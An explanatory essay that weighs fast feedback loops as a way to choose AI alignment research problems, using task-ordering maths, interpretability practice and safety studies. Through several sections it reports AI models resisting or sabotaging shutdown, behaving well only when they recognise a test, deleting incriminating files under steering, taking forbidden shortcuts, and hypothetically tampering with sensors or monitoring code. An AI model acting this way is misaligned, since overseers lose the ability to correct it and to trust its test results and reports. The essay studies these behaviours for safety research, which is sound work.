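# Fast feedback loops as a criterion for choosing alignment research problems

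## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, act as the people who build and use them intend. A common piece of advice for people entering the field is to prefer problems with fast feedback loops, meaning problems on which an experiment soon shows whether an idea works. The advice has supporters inside and outside the large AI companies, but critics call it streetlighting, which means working on problems because they are easy to study instead of working on the ones that need solving.

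Choosing research problems is hard partly because the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Claude's developer Anthropic, explains the worry with a chess comparison. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. People overseeing an AI more competent than human experts would be in the novice's position. Anthropic adds that some problems may appear only once AI systems understand their situation well enough to deceive people. Researchers therefore have to find work on present models that will still be useful later, which Anthropic's alignment researchers describe as a central challenge.

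The field also lacks an agreed test of success. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), an essay on training people to think better, Raemon notes that the most respected alignment researchers still disagree about which parts of the problem are hard and what counts as progress. They also disagree about how much quick results from current systems help with a future event that may never happen.

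### The claim

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, made a clear case for fast feedback in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team believes that research with feedback loops makes faster progress per unit of effort than research without them, and that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter stepping stones. It therefore thinks tighter loops would matter even if artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) were twenty years away.

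In its strongest form, the claim is that a month of work on a problem that gives results quickly produces more progress than a month on one that doesn't, even when the final goal is decades away. This assumes that the distant goal breaks down into nearer steps and that researchers can recognize success at those steps with the models they have. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, accepts both assumptions. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that researchers can already iterate on the underlying challenges, such as overseeing superhuman systems. The two also discussed why success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that the most serious dangers arise where trial and error fails.

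The claim compares rates of progress, which aren't enough to determine which problem to pick. If quick results make work on one problem three times as fast, but solving it is worth a tenth as much as solving a slower one, the slower problem is still the better choice, all else equal. Google DeepMind's team also limits its case to the margin, arguing that the next researcher should lean toward work with a task in view. It agrees that some fraction of the field should follow curiosity without one, and reports that its own members disagree about how much priority such work deserves.

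Supporters give three reasons for the claim. First, fast feedback helps researchers notice their errors. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of course, Neel Nanda (2025) stresses how easily researchers fool themselves, and he relies on objective tasks to catch this. Second, quick results help people see whether a project is progressing, which is why his team measures itself on proxy tasks, meaning tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. Third, newcomers improve faster on problems where they can see how well they did. A commenter on Raemon's essay applies this to study in general, recommending that people learn programming before mathematics because programming gives better feedback.

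### What makes a feedback loop good

A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, seeing a result that bears on whether it worked, and changing course. The same comment distinguishes a loop's speed (how soon the result arrives), noise (how much of the result is chance), and richness (how much the result reveals about what went wrong). An archer has a very fast loop, since the arrow lands a second or two after the shot.

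Alignment needs a fourth property, validity, which is how closely success on the measure tracks success on the real goal. Robin Hogarth made a related distinction between "kind" domains, which give people accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" ones, which give them biased feedback or none. Didau (2015) applies this distinction to teaching in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*. Hogarth's example of a kind domain is weather forecasting, where forecasters soon learn whether it rained, which is exactly what they were trying to predict.

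A loop can be good in one of the four respects and bad in the rest. A high-frequency trading firm learns the outcome of a trade almost at once, but chance decides much of that outcome, the profit or loss is a single number, and gains in a calm market are weak evidence that the strategy would survive a crash. A multiple-choice licensing exam has almost no noise, because the same answers always earn the same mark. However, candidates may wait weeks for only a pass or fail, and the mark may be a poor measure of skill on the job. An air crash inquiry can be very rich, with hundreds of pages on what broke and in what order, but it may take years and concern one flight on a type of aircraft that airlines have since retired.

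Raemon's essay gives an example of feedback that is valid but lacks the other properties. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, judged them partly by whether participants went on to do impressive things. This measure is close to what the organisers wanted, but it takes years to observe, is affected by much besides the workshop, and does not show which exercise helped. Raemon thinks feedback on thinking skills mostly falls into one of two bad patterns: short, reliable loops that miss what people care about, or very long ones in which other causes swamp the effect.

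Scoring a real loop can take some care. The comment under Raemon's essay rates forecasting as slow and poor in information but not very noisy, since the question fixes what will count as a yes. That rating is right about reading the result but less accurate about judging the forecaster, because three in ten of the events someone gives a 70% chance should fail to happen, so one failure shows very little. The commenter also describes an improvement that takes little effort. Forecasters who write out their reasoning beforehand can check each step against the outcome, which makes the loop more informative but no faster.

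### Neighbouring ideas

Fast feedback differs from testability in principle, which requires only that some possible observation, however remote, would settle the question. Current reasoning models write out their working in words, but later ones might use strings of numbers that no person can read. Detecting deception in a model that reasons in such numbers is a testable problem, since someone could build the model and try. Google DeepMind's team calls the problem extremely important but expects little from studying it now, because nobody knows enough about what those models will look like.

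Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. A useful example comes from a rival programme that also claims good feedback loops. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay of December 2025 by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. One test it favours is to replace a model's internal activity with what a proposed explanation predicts, then check whether the model still performs as well. On the strongest metrics of this sort, every existing technique scores exactly zero. This result is clear and can be obtained without future systems, but all the effort so far has not changed it. It is also poor feedback in the sense above, because scores of zero do not show which technique came closest. The essay proposes making progress on weaker metrics and then tightening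 them, so it expects the problem to be tractable, but not by starting with the strictest tests.

Fast feedback is also distinct from ease, because a problem can give constant, exact feedback and still be very hard. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the label "number-go-up" for work whose main test is whether some crisp metric improved. He finds a lot of it in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. AI companies still spend billions of dollars a year on that research. Easy work can also have slow feedback. For example, retraining a model on corrected data may take an afternoon of human work and weeks of computing.

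People probably most often confuse fast feedback with early practical use. Feedback is fast when researchers learn something soon, even if nobody can use it until much later. Google DeepMind's team describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to extract it. Those researchers could find out whether they had succeeded, although nobody had any practical use for the model. The team contrasts this with applied interpretability, where the objective is a real task, such as monitoring for misuse. Google DeepMind set up a separate group for that work, which aims to make models safer in production. In 2023, Anthropic similarly counted new training methods as alignment work even if they were inefficient or would become useful only with more capable systems.

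### Three problems to compare

Three alignment problems show how differently the four properties can combine.

Problem A is to stop a model from behaving differently when it notices a test. In 2025 Anthropic ran its alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then recorded how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt that implied a test and one that implied a conversation with a real user. They subtracted that difference while the model ran, a technique called steering. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

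Problem B is to find out what information a model holds when it may have falsified its own reports and tampered with the sensors that would expose them. For example, an AI that runs a power station might report normal pressure, and the gauge might show the same. The pressure may be normal, or the AI may have altered the gauge. If it altered the gauge well enough, operators in the control room can't tell the two cases apart, although the AI may hold information that distinguishes them.

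Problem C is to formally define an agent that accepts correction, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change its goals. The obvious definitions run into trouble. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. If the designer adds a reward for shutting down on request, the agent may gain a reason to provoke the request. Researchers on this problem work mostly with definitions, proofs and counterexamples, and seldom with a running system.

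| Problem | Speed | Noise | Richness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Behaviour under test | Fast: change the model, rerun the tests | Moderate: the result is a rate over many runs | Good: transcripts show what the model did | Uncertain: today's model stands in for later ones |
| B. Hidden knowledge | Fairly fast with a planted secret, absent in the real case | Low with a planted secret | Moderate: a failed search gives few hints | Doubtful: a planted secret differs from deliberate tampering |
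| C. Accepting correction | Fast for checking a proof, slow for judging a definition | Low for proofs | High: a counterexample exposes the faulty assumption | Unknown: no trained system to compare with |

Problem A is noisier than it may look because misbehaviour is rare. If the true rate is 8%, 100 independent runs will usually produce between about 3 and 14 bad outcomes by chance alone, so detecting a small improvement takes many runs.

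The greater doubt about problem A is whether the measurement is valid. Subtracting a pattern of activity might do more than stop the model from recognising the test. If the pattern also carries something related to misbehaviour, removing it could cause the misbehaviour that the team then counts. Google DeepMind's team does not think this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. It also asks whether the model was recognising tests as tests or only recognising fictional scenarios. Lindsey's group found that several steering patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the blackmail that other steering had revealed. Checking whether the model still mentions tests is the quickest measurement, but it proved a poor guide to whether the model acts as it would outside a test.

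For problem B, the hidden-goal experiment is about as close as current work comes to a usable feedback loop, because the experimenters planted the goal and so know the right answer. Google DeepMind's team praises the work but notes that the searchers had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. A model that had tampered with its gauges would leave no such documents to find. An attempt on the real problem could therefore fail without anyone finding out, which is worse than slow feedback.

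Problem C has two feedback loops, and one is much better than the other. Carlsmith groups mathematics with the ordinary sciences because its methods of checking work are strong and well established. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, can check a proof almost at once. No program can verify that the definition at the top of the proof captures what people mean by accepting correction, or that a trained neural network would satisfy it. To judge either of these, researchers have to rely on what Carlsmith calls "just thinking about it", which he considers a comparatively weak way to evaluate research.

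Researchers have run quick experiments on whether models accept shutdown. A Google DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would be shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied. In a follow-up by Palisade, another research group, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clarified instruction. The DeepMind experiment established a good deal about one model under one prompt, but neither result provides the general definition that problem C requires.

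## How quick results expose mistakes

One argument for fast feedback is that most research ideas are wrong, and quick tests let researchers drop the wrong ones early and spend the time saved on better ideas. If one idea in ten works and a researcher can't tell in advance which one, they will test ten on average to find one that works. That takes 20 weeks at two weeks per test and five years at six months per test.

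Each premise can fail. The claim that most ideas are wrong is hard to check, because researchers seldom publish the ideas they gave up. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) avoids this problem by using about 16,000 proposals, including abandoned ones, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains internet standards. Most studies of innovation start from patents or published papers, which have already passed a selection. In the paper's model, researchers improve an idea while they learn whether others will adopt it, so months spent on a doubtful idea are not entirely wasted, and someone who quits at the first bad result loses the improvement.

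A quick test may also fail to show which ideas are wrong, because it is noisy or invalid, or because some failures never appear in tests. And saving time helps little if a researcher has no better idea to try. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt says that since he began ruling out ideas early, he is usually short of ideas rather than time to implement them.

### Which part of a project to try first

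Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, gives the argument a mathematical form. For a project whose parts must all succeed, such as a proof that rests on several intermediate results, he recommends ordering the parts by how much information each gives per unit of time. He used to start with the easiest parts, and often had to scrap the whole plan when he reached the hard part and hit a fundamental obstacle. Starting with the hardest part isn't right either, because "hard" can mean either likely to fail or slow to finish. A short step that the researcher has never tried should come before a long, fiddly calculation of a familiar kind.

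He offers two ways to quantify this. One is to count the time that an early failure saves. Suppose a project consists of a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. If the short task goes first and fails, the researcher skips the long one, which saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average. If the long task goes first and fails, the researcher skips the short one, which saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes on average. The short task should therefore go first, though the difference is small. If the long task took two hours, or the short one had a 95% chance of success, the long task should go first.

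The other way is to treat failure as something that can strike at any moment, with the same probability in every minute of work. The chance of getting through a task of length t without a failure is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Setting this equal to the task's success probability p gives

λ = −ln(p) / t

and the researcher should do the tasks in decreasing order of λ.

| Task | Chance of success | Duration | Average time saved if it goes first | Failure rate |
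|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.0035 per minute |
| Long | 40% | 240 minutes | 18 minutes | 0.0038 per minute |

Ranking the tasks by failure rate puts the long one first. The time-saved sum gives a different answer because it assumes that a researcher learns of a failure only at the end, so a long task that fails always takes the full four hours. With a constant failure rate, a long task that fails does so after about 102 minutes on average, so trying it first wastes less time.

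The same difference appears in the formulas. Putting the task that saves more time first means ranking tasks by (1 − p)/t, while the failure rate is −ln(p)/t. The numerators are almost equal for a task that will probably succeed (0.10 and 0.105 for the short task) but far apart for one that will probably fail (0.60 and 0.92 for the long one). The time-saved method still works for long projects, because sorting the parts by (1 − p)/t finds the best order directly. Steinhardt thought it became unworkable because K parts can go in K! different orders.

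The disagreement matters little here because the two orders differ by at most six minutes. In Steinhardt's other example, both methods give the same order by a wide margin. A 12-hour task has a 90% chance of success, and a two-hour task has a 65% chance. Doing the two-hour task first saves 4.2 hours on average, compared with 12 minutes for the reverse order, and its failure rate per hour is about 25 times as high.

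Steinhardt invented these numbers, and he says that in practice he can only sort tasks into rough bands of probability. His evidence that the approach works is his own record. He made little progress for more than a year before adopting it, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. He says other changes contributed, so this is weak support for his expectation that readers will at least double their productivity. The ordering rule follows from the assumptions and doesn't depend on that record. Feedback speed matters under the rule because halving the time a part takes doubles its failure rate.

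### Cheap tests before expensive work

Steinhardt expects sorting alone to make research two to three times as efficient. He expects a larger gain from changing the early tasks. The researcher first looks for a quick way to become confident that each part is feasible, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. If a project needs a large dataset and then a model trained on it, building the dataset could take weeks and either step could fail. Downloading a few thousand examples, reading some and computing a few statistics removes much of the doubt in far less time. His basic pattern is to de-risk every part as far as possible before carrying out the work.

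Two of his tools set bounds on what a project can achieve. One is a ceiling, an upper bound that a researcher can find by building the system with a "cheating" version of one component. For example, a team might plan to train a monitor on examples of bad behaviour labelled by a weak AI. Before working on the labeller, the team could train the monitor on perfect labels written by people. If that monitor still misses half of the bad behaviour, no improvement to the labeller will make the plan work.

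A baseline is a lower bound from running a simple or off-the-shelf method. Complicated methods often do worse than simple ones, and a baseline exposes this early. Google DeepMind recommends that interpretability researchers start with prompting, steering or reading the model's reasoning, and design something new only after these have failed. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 work, steering did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, a tool the field had spent years on.

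Steinhardt warns against cheating on the component with the most uncertainty, because the test then leaves the main question open. In problem B, finding out what a deceptive model knows, planting a secret is a sensible shortcut if the main doubt is whether the search tools work at all, but not if the main doubt is whether real concealment resembles the planted kind.

### Choosing between problems

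This model does not cover the choice of which problem to work on. Steinhardt takes the project as fixed and assumes that every part must succeed, so the order of the parts affects only how much time the researcher wastes if the project fails. Choosing a different problem also changes the chance of success and the value of the result.

Choosing problems by failure rate would be absurd, because it means picking whichever one is most likely to fail soonest. Suppose a test on some problem takes a week and has a 1% chance of success. Its failure rate is 4.6 per week, which would put it at or near the top of almost any list. That ranking makes sense for parts of a single project, because the researcher has to get through each part anyway and should learn early if one can't be done.

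A more sensible measure is the chance of success times the value of success, divided by the time taken. Suppose problem X gives a result in a month and problem Y in a year, each has a 20% chance of success, and solving Y is worth 30 times as much as solving X. X then yields 0.2 units of value per month and Y yields 0.5, so Y is the better choice even though X produces failures 12 times as often. With equal odds of success, X would be better only if solving Y were worth less than 12 times as much.

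The argument from error is also no reason to avoid slow problems, which often contain parts that a researcher can de-risk in a few weeks. Steinhardt says that he is not advising people to avoid projects that lack an obviously promising approach, and that one purpose of ruling things out quickly is to make it practical to try long shots.

### What one failure rules out

When an experiment fails, Steinhardt thinks the accurate conclusion is usually that one implementation failed, not that the approach doesn't work. That implementation might be only 0.1% of the possibilities. If an approach has three interacting steps with ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 combinations to try. If the steps could be tested separately, there would be only 30 options. In machine learning, a sound idea can fail because the dataset was too small or because one training setting was wrong, and the failed run may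 look the same in either case.

His remedy is to ask why each attempt failed and look for a reason that applies to the whole family of attempts. In theoretical work, a single counterexample can provide that reason. He admits he spent months on different approaches to one problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had the data to see it after a couple of weeks. His feedback loop was fast enough, but he learned too little from the results. He also thinks a feeling that something won't work should never be enough to rule it out, and he treats that feeling as a reason to try to prove that it won't.

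### How rarity slows the loop

Each run of an AI model may take only minutes, but the feedback loop is slow if the failure that matters is rare. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. It takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because that chance of n clean runs must fall to 5% and ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

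| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Time at ten minutes a run, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 7 months |

Researchers can run many copies at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute. Seeing a failure once also takes far fewer runs than checking a fix. Distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% rate takes about 47,000 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

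The formula also works in reverse. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

### The shutdown result

In the shutdown experiment described above, a quick test corrected an alarming interpretation. Palisade had reported that some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems, sometimes even after a warning to comply. One natural explanation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

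Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a brief investigation of this explanation in July 2025. In the team's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a command to fetch one maths problem at a time. On the third request, it learned that its next request would shut down the machine. It had not yet submitted any answers. Over 1,000 runs, the model made that next request straight away only 7% of the time. The team counted every other action as non-compliance, even looking at a file before complying, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. When the opening message included a warning that the model must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%.

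The team then read the model's written reasoning from the failed runs. It repeatedly mentioned the maths task and the answers that would be lost. In 89% of the failures that followed a warning, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Gemini itself did this classification, and people checked a sample. The team responded with the clarified prompt described earlier, and the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in another 1,000 runs in which the team told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

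Google DeepMind's team holds that researchers can test whether they understand a behaviour by making a small change to the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted, as it did here. But Palisade's experiment was fast too, so speed alone cannot explain the correction. Google DeepMind's team knew what to change because it had read the reasoning, so this example supports rich feedback more than fast feedback.

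The team concludes only that the environment has too many confounders to provide good evidence of self-preservation, and it accepts that resistance could return in a modified setting or a larger sample. Critics in the post's comments thought that even this conceded too little. One argued that the model had worked out that shutdown would block its goal, which is the reasoning that worries people, and that it just cared more about an explicit instruction. Developers can patch each such behaviour with a sentence in the prompt, but they would have to foresee every one. Another critic thought the original warning was hardly ambiguous, since few people told to let someone take their pen during a maths quiz would try to hide it. A reply from the team's side compared the situation to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end early sounds like part of the game.

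Later experiments partly support both sides. Google DeepMind's team tested the clarified prompts from Palisade's follow-up and confirmed that they worked less well than its own. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten newer models on realistic office-style tasks in which a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control, would help. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Vaguer rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, which fits the ambiguity explanation. Blocking the honest route raised it by 15.7 points, from 4 runs in 210 to 37, although the rules still clearly forbade the shortcut. Raising the stakes made no difference. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. In a follow-up with those two, a reminder of the policy reduced how often they took the shortcut when the honest route was blocked, from 13 runs in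 18 to 4.

None of this establishes a motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the evidence for self-preservation as weak because existing tests can't distinguish it from simpler behaviour that the scenario provokes. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, gives an example of why the distinction matters in practice. If a company's coding agent plants a bug in the code that monitors it, the right response depends on whether the agent was scheming or confused.

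In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and, to remove doubt about who was asking, gave each model a way to check that the request came from its operator. On one set of tasks, the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 47.5% of tests without the check and 11.7% with it. Such doubt therefore explains many of the failures, but not all. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these were probably accidental, since in nearly a fifth of all failures on those sessions the model agreed to stop and then chose the action for postponing.

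The best models in that study almost always stopped. Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, failed in about 0.1% of 3,000 tests on one set of tasks. If that were the true rate, a batch of 1,000 independent runs would contain no failures more than a third of the time.

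## Measuring progress on stand-in tasks

Researchers could test explanations of shutdown resistance because some models resist shutdown today. For systems that don't exist yet, they can measure success only on stand-in tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has organised its work around choosing these tasks well, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. During 2025 the team moved away from its earlier aim of reverse-engineering neural networks, which means explaining completely how they compute their answers, partly because it was disappointed by its own progress and other people's.

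### From a distant goal to a task for today

A project of this kind starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help AGI go well. The researchers then choose a North Star, a nearer goal that would be a real step in that direction, and a proxy task they can attempt on today's models. In the team's main example, the theory of change is that people need to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task is to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour. The theory of change usually stays the same, but researchers may refine the North Star or replace the proxy task as they learn more.

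The team judges a proxy task by imagining success at it. If success wouldn't make the researchers believe they had made progress on the North Star, they need a different task. If the aim is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers, one North Star is to find its hidden goals. The planted-goal experiment is a fair proxy for that, despite the weakness described earlier. Another North Star is to detect the AI's lies. Researchers could try to detect a model's false answers in ordinary use, such as when someone asks whether it faked a test result, but they would first need good evidence that the model was deceiving people rather than mistaken. The team thinks it is reasonable to leave lie detection alone until someone finds better examples.

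It also helps to ask what a failure would show, because researchers may wrongly abandon a good method if it could easily fail the task for an unrelated reason.

According to Nanda, the scheme needs both the objective task, which helps researchers check that a finding is true, and the North Star, which helps them check that it is useful. Someone could correctly predict exactly how a tiny network adds two numbers without bringing any safety goal closer.

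If a project aims to understand something, a prediction that could turn out false can take the place of a benchmark. For instance, the team had claimed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, deleting that direction should make the model comply, which is easy to test. The team prefers predictions about behaviour to ones phrased in interpretability concepts, so it counts "steering with this vector increases blackmail" as better evidence than "this feature seems to represent test awareness". Researchers can also add conditions that make a task more like the future problem. For example, to imitate a model whose answers no person can judge, they can choose not to read a current model's answers and show them only to a weaker model.

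One project the team supervised, by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, kept the same theory of change and proxy task throughout. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. The proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example contained such a cue and stop the model from learning it, without changing the data. They tried several datasets, and several methods failed. The method that worked removed the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept. For example, it could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

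Once researchers have a task, the team wants them to start with the simple methods listed earlier and with prefilling, which forces the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". Prefilling was among the best ways to extract secrets from a model. Complicated methods take longer to try and have more settings to tune, more code and more places for bugs. These problems are worse on the largest models, where experiments are slow and expensive. The team suggests spending a few days on simple methods. If those methods fail, it wants researchers to find out why before designing a new one, and then to compare the new method with the old ones.

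The team sets a time limit for projects that start from curiosity rather than a task. Researchers start in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, such as a reasoning model or real misbehaviour by a deployed model, and explore freely. Every few days they review what they have found. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings, ideally with help from someone outside the project. The team uses a two-week limit, which it calls aggressive, and accepts that some areas, such as designing new model architectures, need longer. If researchers can't find a task, they should drop the direction or extend the time once, with a new limit. They can still try a different approach to the same problem for another two weeks.

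Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked this way when they compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model rechecks its work. When they supplied the "Wait", the base model could also reconsider fairly well, which suggested that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. They tested this with a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

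The researchers chose this task after they had the idea, which the team allows. A task chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance, because researchers can pick one they expect the idea to pass. The team is aware of this risk. In another of its projects, steering could change whether a model said "I don't know". Many steering vectors would do that, but the team considers the result meaningful because the search that produced this vector made no reference to refusing to answer.

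### The sparse autoencoder years

Much of the team's case for proxy tasks comes from its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it spent much of 2024 studying. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the list as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

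x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the SAE for using many directions at once, so most f values are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a concept people can name, such as fictional content. The team thought SAEs might let them read any activation this way, which would have made many other interpretability problems far easier.

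Two quantities describe how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a model's activation x as a sum of a few directions. Sparsity is how few directions it uses for each activation, and reconstruction error is how far the sum is from x. Researchers can also replace x with the reconstruction inside the model and measure how much of its performance the model keeps. An SAE can reduce its error by using more directions, so researchers compare designs at the same sparsity. They get results soon after training, with little noise.

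Over several months the team found designs that scored better and showed that the technique still worked on frontier models. But Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. Zero error would have been a wonderful result, but it seemed highly unrealistic. Nobody knew what to conclude from a smaller but nonzero error, or how small it had to be before SAEs became useful for anything in particular. Reducing the error was a poor proxy by the team's later test, because success would not have changed anyone's mind about the real goal. Larger SAEs also found new concepts in the remaining error, so it wasn't just noise.

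The team learned much more when it asked what people could do with SAEs. One prediction was that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on text unlike its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It also got poor results using SAEs to make models forget information.

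An overlapping group of researchers got similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets, but simple baselines did about as well. They don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described these results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones. They also suggested that reconstruction loss, which newer SAE designs had improved, may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

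SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. They helped reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and they helped searchers extract a planted goal. The team therefore sees SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, but thinks that researchers who already have a concept in mind will usually do better with a dataset and a probe or steering. One exception the team cites is a study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

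In hindsight, the team believes that it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had used proxy tasks from the start, but nobody can test this. The evidence shows that the reconstruction metric was a poor guide to several practical uses of SAEs, but not that SAEs can never provide the general understanding that first motivated the work. Researchers who still want full reverse-engineering, such as Leo Gao at OpenAI, prefer to measure how complete an explanation is.

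*SAEBench* (2025) introduced tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that go beyond reconstruction and sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs, one family of designs, were much better at separating concepts from each other on these tests, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Researchers who ranked designs by reconstruction alone would have passed them over.

The new tests may also mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six of them. Researchers improve SAE design through many small comparisons, adopting the winning variant each time and building on it. These gains add up when the tests are reliable, but noisy tests lead researchers to put effort into changes that only look better and to miss real improvements. The audit checks the tests for properties that any good test should have, because nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model and so there is no right answer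 to compare the tests with.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Google DeepMind's team presents the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit as a case of interpretability researchers fixing a broken alignment test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report for the model, supports the figures given earlier (0% misaligned behaviour before steering and about 8% after) but suggests a more modest conclusion.

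Sonnet 4.5's 0% score means it never did anything harmful in 100 synthetic scenarios that tempted it to, for example by deleting evidence against itself. In more than 80% of the scenarios, it remarked that it might be in a test. The scenarios were also very similar to ones Anthropic had used in training, so even without test awareness, a good score would have been weak evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

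To suppress the awareness, Anthropic picked 14 patterns of internal activity that seemed related to it. Ten were SAE features and four were differences between pairs of contrasting prompts. Steering against each one made the model mention tests less often. Most of the patterns gave either no misaligned actions or a rate between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%, so the 8% is the high end of 14 attempts. As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

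The effect was also smaller on other tests:

| Test | Mentions of tests, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

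Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models but not all of it. The first row supports this only weakly, because eight bad outcomes in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%. The research sabotage scenarios show a much clearer difference. Google DeepMind's team overstates the case in writing that the tests "were measuring evaluation awareness" rather than alignment, because the tests seem to have measured both.

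The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and seldom pursued a goal of its own. In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been passing company techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, but the model could delete the files unnoticed. Without steering, it refused and said nothing about being tested. With steering, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model carry out whatever actions were available without thinking about ethics, or may have slightly damaged its reasoning.

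Anthropic also can't rule out that the steering itself caused the misbehaviour by removing more than test awareness. It thinks this is unlikely because the paired prompts didn't refer to good or bad behaviour.

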